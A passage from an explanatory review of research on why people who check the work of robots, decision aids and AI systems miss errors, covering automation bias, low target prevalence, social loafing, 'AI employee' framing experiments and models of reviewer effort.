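Panda was extremely predictable, since it marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks. But another result in the 1993 paper counts against complacency as an explanation. When monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The students in Berlin also had only one task, but it was probably harder, because a glance at an instrument can reveal a malfunction, whereas finding a hairline scratch takes a search. People with no other task may be willing to monitor a few instruments and still tire of searching circuit boards.

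In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency in terms of attention. People can attend to only so much at once, and they shift their attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. On this account, they may be working as hard as ever, but on something else.

Performance on other tasks can distinguish complacency from loafing, because complacent people have merely moved their attention and should do better at those tasks. In Cymek and Manzey's chemical plant experiment with human partners, second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone, which fits loafing better. The Panda experiment gave students no other job, so any attention they withdrew from the boards probably went to their own thoughts.

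### Letting the machine decide

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or an error of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

If a second checker overlooks a defect because Panda did not mark it, that is an error of omission. But the checker might instead see a faint scratch, notice that Panda has passed the board and decide not to mark it. That is closer to an error of commission, because the checker has the right information but defers to the robot. Both are counted as missed defects, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the count alone.

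Professionals also make errors of commission. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made better decisions with an automated aid than without one when the aid was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended what to do than when it only identified the type of icing.

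### Looking without seeing

Onnasch (who later worked on the Panda study), Manzey and Reichenbach studied what people looked at before they followed wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students managed the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When an alarm went off, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They could click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group had none. The researchers warned the students who had the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

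The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. Of the students who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The time students spent on each reading was more informative, because those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as usual. The two groups had spent the same time per reading while the aid was working, so nobody could have used the earlier recordings to predict who would miss the error. The same could be true of the Panda experiment, where the tests of effort covered only the blocks in which the robot made no mistakes.

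In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues tested whether students had taken in the readings they opened. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

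Psychologists use the term inattentive processing, or looking but not seeing, when a person looks at relevant information without taking it in. The evidence for it here is direct but comes from only four people. Memory might also explain part of the result. Students who had just accepted a diagnosis may have filled a gap in their memory with the value it implied, while those who had noticed a contradiction had good reason to remember it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four recalled every reading they had checked.

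The spacecraft experiment makes the Berlin researchers' account of the Panda result more plausible, because it shows that people can carry out every check and still miss what is in front of them. It also shows that this can happen with ordinary software. But inattentive processing only describes how people miss a defect. Their attention could have dropped because of loafing, complacency or boredom.

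### Early mistakes, experience and trust

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report *p* < .03 for this difference. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a two-sided *p* of about .05.

More experience with a faultless aid, however, did not make students less careful. Among those who had never seen it fail, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did so after 20. This counts against the suggestion that students who checked after Panda became less suspicious during an hour of correct marks.

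People's trust in the aid did not closely match how carefully they checked it. Students' trust fell after the aid made an early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for students who had seen no mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Merritt and colleagues in which changes in people's trust did not predict whether they noticed an aid's failures. So even if the Berlin researchers had asked students how much they trusted Panda, the answers might not have explained who missed the defects.

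### What eye and mouse recordings miss

Airline pilots can also look at a display without acting on it. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a 2007 study that Mumaw ran with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Twenty experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers tracked their eyes. At one point, the autopilot was in a mode that would not start the descent when it should. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing about it.

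*Lean back or lean in?* cites this study as a parallel to the Panda result, but Mumaw and Billman point out that some of the pilots may not have understood what the mode does. They may have read the display correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. The Berlin students are less likely to have missed a crack because they didn't know what to look for, since they had to find one defect of each type on a printout before they could start.

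Searchers often miss targets in places they have looked at. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* cites estimates that only 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammograms were in areas the radiologist had not searched. In most of the remaining cases, the radiologist had presumably looked in the right area and still missed the target.

The Panda figures suggest something similar. Students uncovered about 90% of each board, so if defects could appear anywhere on a board, about 10% of them would have stayed blurred. Second checkers missed 34% of the defects. On that estimate, they had uncovered more than two-thirds of the defects they missed. The true proportion may be higher, because students probably learned to skip places where defects never appeared.

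Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why gaze doesn't always match attention. A pilot's mind may wander, or the pilot may be listening to a radio message while looking at a display. Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision. Having people sharpen a blurred image with the mouse largely removes the problem of peripheral vision, but researchers still can't tell whether people's minds are wandering.

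According to Mumaw and Billman, the best evidence that someone has noticed something is that they take the right action. In circuit board inspection, the right action is marking the defect, so it can't serve as a measure of effort separate from detections. Mumaw and Billman also suggest briefly hiding the display and asking people what it showed. In an inspection experiment, researchers could blank the screen at random moments and ask what was in the last area the person uncovered. This would work even on boards with no defects, so it would measure attention separately from detections.

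The existing mouse recordings might also help. Second checkers who paused over an unmarked defect before moving on probably saw it and decided to leave it, while those who passed over it at their usual speed probably did not notice it. The Berlin researchers have put their data online, so anyone could try this analysis if the files include mouse positions.

Factories would probably gain little from showing inspectors which parts of a board they have already covered. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, used eye tracking to mark the areas people had already inspected, hoping they would notice what they had skipped. The marking did not improve their search, perhaps because people miss many targets in areas they have already looked at.

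### When there is little to find

People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

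In the Panda experiment, solo inspectors had a defect to find on about one board in four. Second checkers saw the same boards, but every defect on the first 240 was already marked, so they searched for about an hour with no unmarked defects to find. Over the whole session, they had five unmarked defects to find on 320 boards, or one for every 64.

Second checkers missed 34% of those five defects and solo inspectors missed 15%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Wolfe's two miss rates differ by 23 points. The tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the low-prevalence effect is large enough to explain the whole gap even if having a partner made no difference.

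Cymek's search for the letter E is harder to explain this way. Second checkers also went through 240 images with no unmarked target, but then found almost as many targets as solo inspectors. The partner's obvious failure in the last block may have made second checkers more alert. Targets were also already rare for the solo inspectors, appearing in only one image in ten. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that miss rates can reach or exceed 40% when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, and Cymek's solo inspectors missed 64%.

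It is also unclear whether a marked defect counts as a target. If people's attention depends on how often they see a defect, prevalence was the same for both groups, because second checkers saw all 72 marked defects. If it depends on how often they have to find one themselves, prevalence was zero for second checkers. Researchers could test the effect of rarity by giving solo inspectors 240 faultless boards, followed by 80 boards with five defects. If these inspectors missed as many defects as the students who checked after Panda, rarity alone would be enough to explain the result.

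### Why people miss rare targets

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons why people miss rare targets. They may want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or they may give up too soon on images that seem empty. People who checked boards after Panda did not spend measurably less time on each one, so giving up early is an unlikely explanation, but they may still have wanted stronger evidence before calling something a defect.

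Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, shows how to test this. Suppose that every spot on a board strikes the inspector as more or less like a defect, and that the inspector marks any spot above a certain threshold. Suppose also that the impressions made by real defects and by harmless spots follow bell curves of equal width. For detections to fall from 85% to 66%, the threshold has to rise by

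1.036 − 0.412 = 0.624

standard deviations. If the inspector used to mark 5% of harmless spots by mistake, the higher threshold would cut this to just over 1%.

Inattention would reduce defects found and false alarms by the same proportion. An inspector who stopped noticing anything on 22% of the boards would also find 66% of the defects instead of 85%, but false alarms would fall only from 5% to about 4%. Reluctance to mark would reduce false alarms more, so the size of the drop would suggest which explanation is right.

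The published Panda results do not include false alarms, but the 73% drop among second checkers in Cymek's experiment with visible marks looks more like reluctance than inattention.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, which would link the low-prevalence effect to inattention. On this account, a second checker with almost nothing to find would start thinking about something else, keep moving the mouse and uncover a crack without noticing it.

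Mind wandering would also help explain why more time does not solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback on them, and it also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

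### Marks that draw attention

Visible marks can also interfere with a search. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, found that task-relevant visual cues can make people stop searching too soon. In the first three blocks of the Panda experiment, second checkers saw an average of 1.2 marks on each screen of four boards. After verifying those marks, a checker might easily have felt that the screen was finished. But second checkers searched for as long as solo inspectors, so any harm from the marks probably came from where they concentrated rather than from stopping early.

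Radiologists have long known that people who find one abnormality are more likely to miss another in the same image. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reviews research on this effect. The effect cannot easily explain all of the defects people missed after Panda had checked the boards. Only three boards in each block had two defects, so at least two of the five unmarked defects were on boards with no marks at all. Solo inspectors could also have missed a second defect after finding the first.

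An aid can make a search worse even if it does not point to a particular place. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds per bag. People used the mouse to uncover a small part of each image at a time. For half of the bags, an aid showed a red signal if it classified the bag as containing a weapon and a green signal if not. The aid was right 85% of the time, but people did worse overall with it than without it.

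According to Zhang and colleagues, aids can do more harm than good when their reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. The luggage aid was more reliable than that and still did harm. Rieger and colleagues conclude that an aid may not help unless it is better at the task than the person. However, the luggage aid is a poor model for Panda because eight of the nine errors it made in every 60 bags were false alarms. People may have learned to doubt its red signals, whereas Panda gave students no false alarms.

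People can miss fewer targets if they search before seeing the machine's results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared people who saw a computer's marks on a mammogram from the start with people who first searched without them. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers in total and made no more false alarms. When the computer was right, however, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start.

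Other researchers had worried that people would search less carefully if they knew the computer's marks would follow, but these results suggest that the benefits of searching first outweigh this risk. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a study of time pressure that has the same main title as the spacecraft paper, also found that an aid helped only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

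These results do not prove that visible marks cause people to miss defects, because hiding the marks also changes the task. Second checkers who cannot see the robot's marks have to find every defect, so the defects they are looking for are no longer rare.

### Was the robot a tool or a teammate?

Kathleen Richardson objected that the students in the Panda study had let a tool do what they thought it could do, as workers always have. In the article republished by SHRM, she added that "this anthropomorphism is getting out of hand." The experiments on automated aids provide considerable support for her objection. People followed a wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation and did worse with the luggage aid, though they were not asked to think of the software as a colleague in either experiment.

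*Lean back or lean in?* argues for calling the robot a teammate. Industrial robots used to work apart from people for safety, and workers operated them like other tools. Newer robots increasingly share a workspace and a goal with people. A person who merely works in the same place as a robot has no shared task to loaf on. Loafing becomes likely when the two share a goal and nobody can tell from the result who contributed what. On this view, a robot is a teammate because of how the work is organised, regardless of how the worker feels about it, so Panda would count as one.

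A defender of the loafing explanation could add that people can loaf without liking or even meeting their partner. The students who pulled less hard on a rope in the 1970s were relying on teammates who grunted but did not pull. People ease off when their effort seems unnecessary or when nobody can judge it, and both conditions can apply to someone who checks after a robot.

But this reply makes the theory very hard to distinguish from Richardson's. If a teammate is anything that makes a person's own effort less necessary, loafing beside a robot and relying on a tool are the same thing. Social loafing is a separate explanation only if social details make a difference, such as whether people believe a colleague did the first check or that someone will judge their share of the work. The Panda experiment did not vary these details separately, so Richardson's simpler explanation is at least as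 good.

Her prediction that a bonus would help also has some support from experiments on visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. People found more of the rare targets when different targets paid different amounts than when all paid the same. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. A bonus for each defect the robot missed might therefore make second checkers more careful without making them as good as solo inspectors.

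### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares predictions about the gap in detections between second checkers and solo inspectors. The predictions are partly guesswork because most of these theories were not developed for inspection after a robot. Inattentive processing has no row because any of the four explanations could produce it. In the column on hidden marks, people know their partner has already checked the boards but must find and mark every defect themselves.

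An early error by the robot would be a particularly useful test. One extra defect to find hardly changes how rare defects are, so a large improvement after a single error would count against the low-prevalence effect as an explanation. The spacecraft experiment found such an improvement, although in a diagnosis task instead of a visual search. This test would not separate loafing from complacency, because people have reason to search harder behind an unreliable partner under both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to compare a human partner with a machine that has the same record of errors.

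| Explanation | Human, robot or plain software as partner | Marks hidden | One early error by the robot | Individual performance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Gap with any partner that feels like a teammate; probably smallest with plain software | Gap remains if people know how good their partner is | Gap shrinks, because people feel more needed | Gap shrinks, unless people still feel unnecessary |
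| Automation complacency and automation bias | Similar gap with robot and software; smaller with a human | Gap shrinks, but may not disappear if people know the machine is reliable | Gap shrinks and stays smaller | Gap may shrink, because people have more reason to catch the machine's errors |
| Low-prevalence effect | Same gap with all three, and also for people alone with few defects to find | Gap disappears, because people have every defect to find | Little change | Gap may shrink a little, because motivation helps people find rare targets |
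| Pull of visible marks | Same gap with all three | Gap disappears | Little change | Little change |

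## Experiments on reviewing the work of AI systems

Office workers now check the work of AI systems without bodies, such as programs that draft budgets or job descriptions. If people search less carefully after Panda because a robot is in the room, software should not have the same effect. But if they do so because missed defects seem to be someone else's responsibility, giving a program a name and a job title might be enough to make people check its work less carefully.

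Boston University professor Emma Wiles and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested the effect of a job title. Everyone in their experiment reviewed the same work, and only the description of its author changed. Rarer errors or distracting marks, which might explain the Panda result, therefore can't explain a difference between the groups.

### One set of documents, three supposed authors

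Wiles became interested when two human resources (HR) executives said at a conference that treating AI agents like real employees increased productivity, according to *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. An AI agent is a program that takes several steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. Wiles and her colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said they already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

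In the experiment, each manager received five documents with planted errors, such as HR job descriptions or finance budgets, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the drafts. They told another group that the author was Alex, a human employee the manager supervised, and a third that it was "ALEX-3, an AI employee" the manager supervised.

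The researchers preregistered their plan as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). They assigned the labels at random and balanced the groups by field, by how often managers reviewed others' work and by how often they used AI. All the managers had at least two years' experience and regularly handled documents of this kind. The final analysis covered 813 managers, close to the 790 the researchers had expected after dropouts and failed attention checks.

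Across the whole sample, the label made only a small and not statistically significant difference to how many errors managers found. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who thought ALEX-3 had produced the documents found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. This figure comes from HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes the July 2026 version of the paper.

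In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil (2026) discusses a newer version and reports the drop as 17%. In the same subgroup, about 72% of managers asked for an additional review under the "AI employee" label, compared with 50% under the "AI tool" label. Under the "AI employee" label, managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors and the AI about 8 points more.

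### Where the figure of 18% comes from

Some accounts give a slightly larger drop and apply it to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises an article in Harvard Business Review and reports, without mentioning organisation charts, that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18% figure and adds that people were 44% more likely to pass questionable work to a manager for further review. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, gives no percentage but also describes the drop in errors found as a general result.

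The 18% is almost certainly an earlier estimate for the same subgroup. BCG reports it alongside accountability shifts of 9 and 8 points, and Heil gives the same two shifts for managers whose companies had AI on the chart. O'Donnell's 44% also matches Heil's subgroup, because 72% is 44% more than 50%.

An 18% loss among all managers would also be hard to reconcile with the small difference in the full sample. If 23% of managers found 16% fewer errors and the label had no effect on the rest, the average loss would be about

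0.23 × 16% = 3.7%

or roughly a fifth of the figure in the press. The gaps between 16%, 17% and 18% are unimportant. An estimate from a small subgroup can easily move by a point when researchers adjust their statistical model or exclude a few more people.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If the 23% held in the final sample, the subgroup had about 187 managers, or 62 for each label. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least half a standard deviation, compared with about a quarter of a standard deviation in the full sample. Significant results from small groups also tend to overestimate the true effect.

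Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways. If they examine ten unrelated subgroups in which the label has no effect, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. Wiles and colleagues did not use organisation charts to balance their groups, and Heil notes that organisation charts were not the main subgroup split in their registered plan.

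That doesn't mean they went looking for a lucky result. Whether a company already has "AI employees" is an obvious thing to examine in an experiment about them, and the changes in detections, requests for review and accountability all fit the same explanation. But these measures came from the same managers, so they support each other less than results from separate experiments would.

Even if the drop is real, organisation charts may not be the cause. The researchers chose at random which label each manager saw, but the companies decided whether to put AI on the chart. Companies that did so may have adopted AI earlier or bought better systems. Managers there may have learned to expect fewer mistakes from an "AI employee" than from an "AI tool", which could make them search less.

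To show that company practice matters, researchers need to compare the label's effect in companies that list AI agents with its effect in companies that don't. With these sample sizes, the two effects would have to differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The experiment also can't show which part of the label mattered, because ALEX-3 had a name, a job and a supervisor, and the tool had none of these.

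### Responsibility or misplaced trust?

Wiles thinks the cause is a loss of responsibility. She told HCAMag that people who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe Steve had made it. One manager in the study worked with an agent called Kevin, and Krass reports that when something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

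According to Wiles, managers expect to answer for the errors of the people they supervise and for work they produce with a tool. An AI employee is different because someone else in the company decided to bring it in, so managers can blame the technical team or the executives who wanted it.

The requests for extra review fit this explanation better than they fit automation complacency. A manager who believed that ALEX-3 did excellent work would have little reason to ask a colleague to check it. Heil also reports that managers who thought a human employee had produced the documents checked more of them personally and asked for less extra review. Delegating work therefore doesn't seem to make managers careless if they still feel responsible for the result.

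However, managers who knew they had only skimmed the documents would also have good reason to ask for a second opinion, whatever made them skim. The requests also depended heavily on cost. According to Krass, 98% of the control group asked for another review when it was free and 45% when it was costly.

The additional reviews might make up for the errors that managers missed. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors, and managers find 50 of them under the "AI tool" label and 42 under the "AI employee" label. Suppose also that the second reviewer finds half of the remaining errors in the documents they receive.

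| Label | Found by the manager | Documents passed on | Found by the second reviewer | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| AI employee | 42 | 72% | 20.9 | 62.9 |

The company catches almost the same number of errors either way but pays for 44% more second reviews. Matthew Kropp, a BCG researcher, made a similar point to Rogelberg when he said that passing work on creates "churn and excess overhead". If the second reviewer also relaxes and finds only a quarter of the remaining errors, the totals are about 56 and 52, so quality also falls. Wiles and colleagues did not follow the documents any further, so their experiment can't show which outcome occurs.

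Giving AI a job title had no clear benefit to offset these drawbacks. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues found that treating AI as an employee did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it. According to Rogelberg, it also made people 7% more concerned that AI would replace them and 10% less trusting of how their workplace would use it.

### Tools, teammates and accountability

Wiles recommends that companies make a named person responsible for each AI agent's work. Her experiment did not test this, but one of two experiments by Saeed Nosratabadi varied accountability directly. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 400 people screened potential investments for a venture capital fund with an AI that the researchers presented as either an analytical tool or a teammate. It examined whether people loafed more when the AI was presented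 as a teammate, whether they did so because the AI seemed more able to act on its own, and whether the effect depended on how subjective the task was.

In the second experiment, another 400 people moderated online content. The researchers again varied whether the AI was a tool or a teammate, and also whether people's accountability was low or high. Content moderation is closer to inspection than the first experiment's task, since moderators also look through a stream of items for ones that should not pass.

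Nosratabadi concludes that presenting AI as a teammate causes social loafing, and that the second experiment replicated the effect. The published description omits the size of the effect and whether accountability reduced it. With 200 people per label, either experiment could reliably detect an overall effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is smaller than the average loss of 0.44 that Karau and Williams found in human groups.

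Detecting whether accountability changes the effect is much harder, because researchers must compare two differences, each between groups of about 100. If a teammate label reduced effort by 0.44 standard deviations and accountability removed the loss completely, an experiment of this size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the change, so researchers could conclude little from a null result. Cymek's experiments with human pairs remain better evidence that accountability can work, because people who expected individual feedback monitored about as carefully as people working alone.

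People can feel more responsible for a mistake when they work with an AI than when they work with a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about a mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans. The scenario didn't indicate which member was at fault. When participants imagined themselves as one of the members, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale if their teammate was an AI than if it was a person.

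The pattern held for minor mistakes as well as serious wrongdoing. Participants who judged somebody else's team also assigned the human member 11 points more responsibility for a filing error. None of the four studies was preregistered, but the effect appeared in all of them.

This seems to contradict the finding that managers shifted accountability to ALEX-3, but Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool, whereas the loan studies compared an AI teammate with a human one. People may feel most responsible when using a tool, less so when working with an AI teammate, and least so when sharing a decision with a human equal.

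The explanation in the loan studies also fits this order. Participants thought an AI had less freedom than a person to act differently, so they held its human teammate responsible. A name and a job title may make an AI seem more independent and move some of the blame back to it. But these participants only read about a mistake and judged it, whereas Wiles's managers had to look for errors. Someone who would accept the blame for missing an error might still not search carefully enough to find it.

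### Groups that share a chatbot

Experiments on group work with chatbots give less reason to expect loafing. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas on Discord with help from a chatbot. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase social loafing.

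Seven groups can show that loafing is not inevitable but are too few to rule out a moderate average loss of effort. Brainstorming also lets people easily contribute something the chatbot has not, which someone checking after a reliable robot can rarely do.

*Idle Minds* (2025) describes a series of experiments on whether the presence of AI makes people loaf. The effect varied with how present the AI seemed and with people's confidence in their own knowledge. An average across everyone could therefore hide the difference between people who loaf and people who don't.

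### Does a better AI make people worse?

Economists studied reduced effort in work with AI before researchers began to compare job titles. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), people stop checking because the AI is good enough that checking is rarely worth the trouble, whether or not they see it as a colleague.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good or bad. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the candidate is more likely to be good. The AI's precision is *a*. At *a* = 1 its scores are worthless, and they become more informative as *a* rises. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

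*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can either follow the AI without effort or make an effort, which costs *C* and always leads to the right decision. Following the AI is therefore better whenever the AI's chance of being wrong is below *C*.

The arithmetic is simple when *a* = 2, because the formula then reduces to *s* and every score is equally common. Suppose *C* is 0.2, so the effort is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of error above 20%. The recruiter follows the AI when the score is below 0.2 or above 0.8, which is 40% of the time, and is wrong in 10% of those cases. Overall accuracy is 96%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives these results.

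| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases the recruiter does not check | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 65% | 10% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
| 82% | 61% | 95.7% |
| 88% | 74% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 94% | 98.8% |

Joint accuracy falls as the AI improves from useless to fairly good, and then rises again. This is Dell'Acqua's central result, that a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. The loss in this example is small, though, at 0.3 points when the AI improves from 75% to 82%. Many employers would accept that loss because the same improvement means the recruiter no longer has to check about a fifth of the candidates.

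The top row looks strange because Dell'Acqua assumed, to keep the mathematics simple, that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong. He notes that the basic conflict between the AI's quality and human effort would remain if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect. But the assumption implies that the recruiter and the AI together are at least as accurate as the AI alone, and in his experiment they were less accurate.

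### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested this, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

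Recruiters with the worse AI made more accurate decisions than those with the good AI. They also spent more time and effort on each résumé and were less likely to follow the AI automatically. These differences came from the more experienced recruiters, who improved on the worse AI's advice but did less well than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) questions whether the result is a warning about inattention. Collins calculates from the paper's figures that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the good AI. The gap between recruiters using the two AIs, which made the experiment well known, is therefore one percentage point. The good AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters would have done much better if they had always followed it.

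A recruiter who was completely "asleep at the wheel" would have approved every recommendation from the good AI and scored 85%. The recruiters scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled it in at least one decision in ten, and they were usually wrong when they did. They put in less effort but still trusted their own judgement, and this combination was less accurate than either careful checking in Dell'Acqua's model or no checking at all.

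Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua told some recruiters that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and told others that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have reacted to those words instead of the accuracy percentages. According to Collins, the preregistration highlighted a confidence rating as the measure of decision quality, and the difference on that measure only just reached significance after Dell'Acqua added some controls. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

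If he is right, these results are almost the reverse of the Panda experiment's. People who checked after Panda missed more defects, though they showed no measurable drop in search time or area uncovered. The recruiters with the good AI clearly spent less time and effort, but it is uncertain whether this made their decisions worse.

### How much the lost effort costs

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment that estimated the effect of lost effort. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true. GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, when the experiment took place.

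Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. But this only slightly reduced the quality of the information people gathered themselves, and the benefit of seeing a more precise prediction outweighed the loss. When people made the final decision, they did best if they saw the AI's full assessment. Dell'Acqua had concluded that employers might sometimes do better with a less accurate AI, but Agarwal and colleagues found no such advantage in fact-checking.

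A larger problem was that people gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, since people responded to the AI's predictions about as strongly as they should have. The recruiters who overruled a good AI may have made the same mistake.

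The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements in a second stage of the experiment, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of their forecast. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still judge a substantial share of the statements, but the best combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

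This approach depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably. The article describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI gets more reliable.

One difficulty with Kathleen Richardson's suggestion of a bonus for spotting errors is that it would be easiest to apply where the robot makes the most mistakes. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at €1, and always catches a mistake if there is one. If the AI makes a mistake in one document out of ten, a bonus of €10 for each mistake caught is enough to make checking worthwhile. If it makes a mistake in one out of a thousand, the bonus has to be €1,000. The expected payment per document is still €1, but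 a reviewer might work for months without receiving anything.

People may also respond very differently to the same incentive. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) models rational workers who decide how much of an AI's output to verify by weighing the benefits and drawbacks to themselves. In the model, very small differences in workers' ability to verify the output can lead some to check well and others to delegate too much. A few people checking after a robot might therefore miss most of its errors while the rest miss almost none, even though none of them is biased towards machines.

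### How close these tasks come to inspection

In Wiles's experiment, as in the circuit board inspection, a person reviewed finished work containing errors whose locations the researchers knew. But the managers were professionals reviewing familiar documents, while the people who checked after Panda were students.

But ALEX-3 was the supposed author of the documents, and the managers were the first to check them. A closer equivalent in a factory would be a robot that assembles boards and a person who is the first to inspect them. The managers had no earlier check that might make theirs feel unnecessary, and no time to learn how reliable ALEX-3 was. If a job title reduces detections even under these conditions, its effect might add to that of following a reliable first checker, but no experiment here combined the two.

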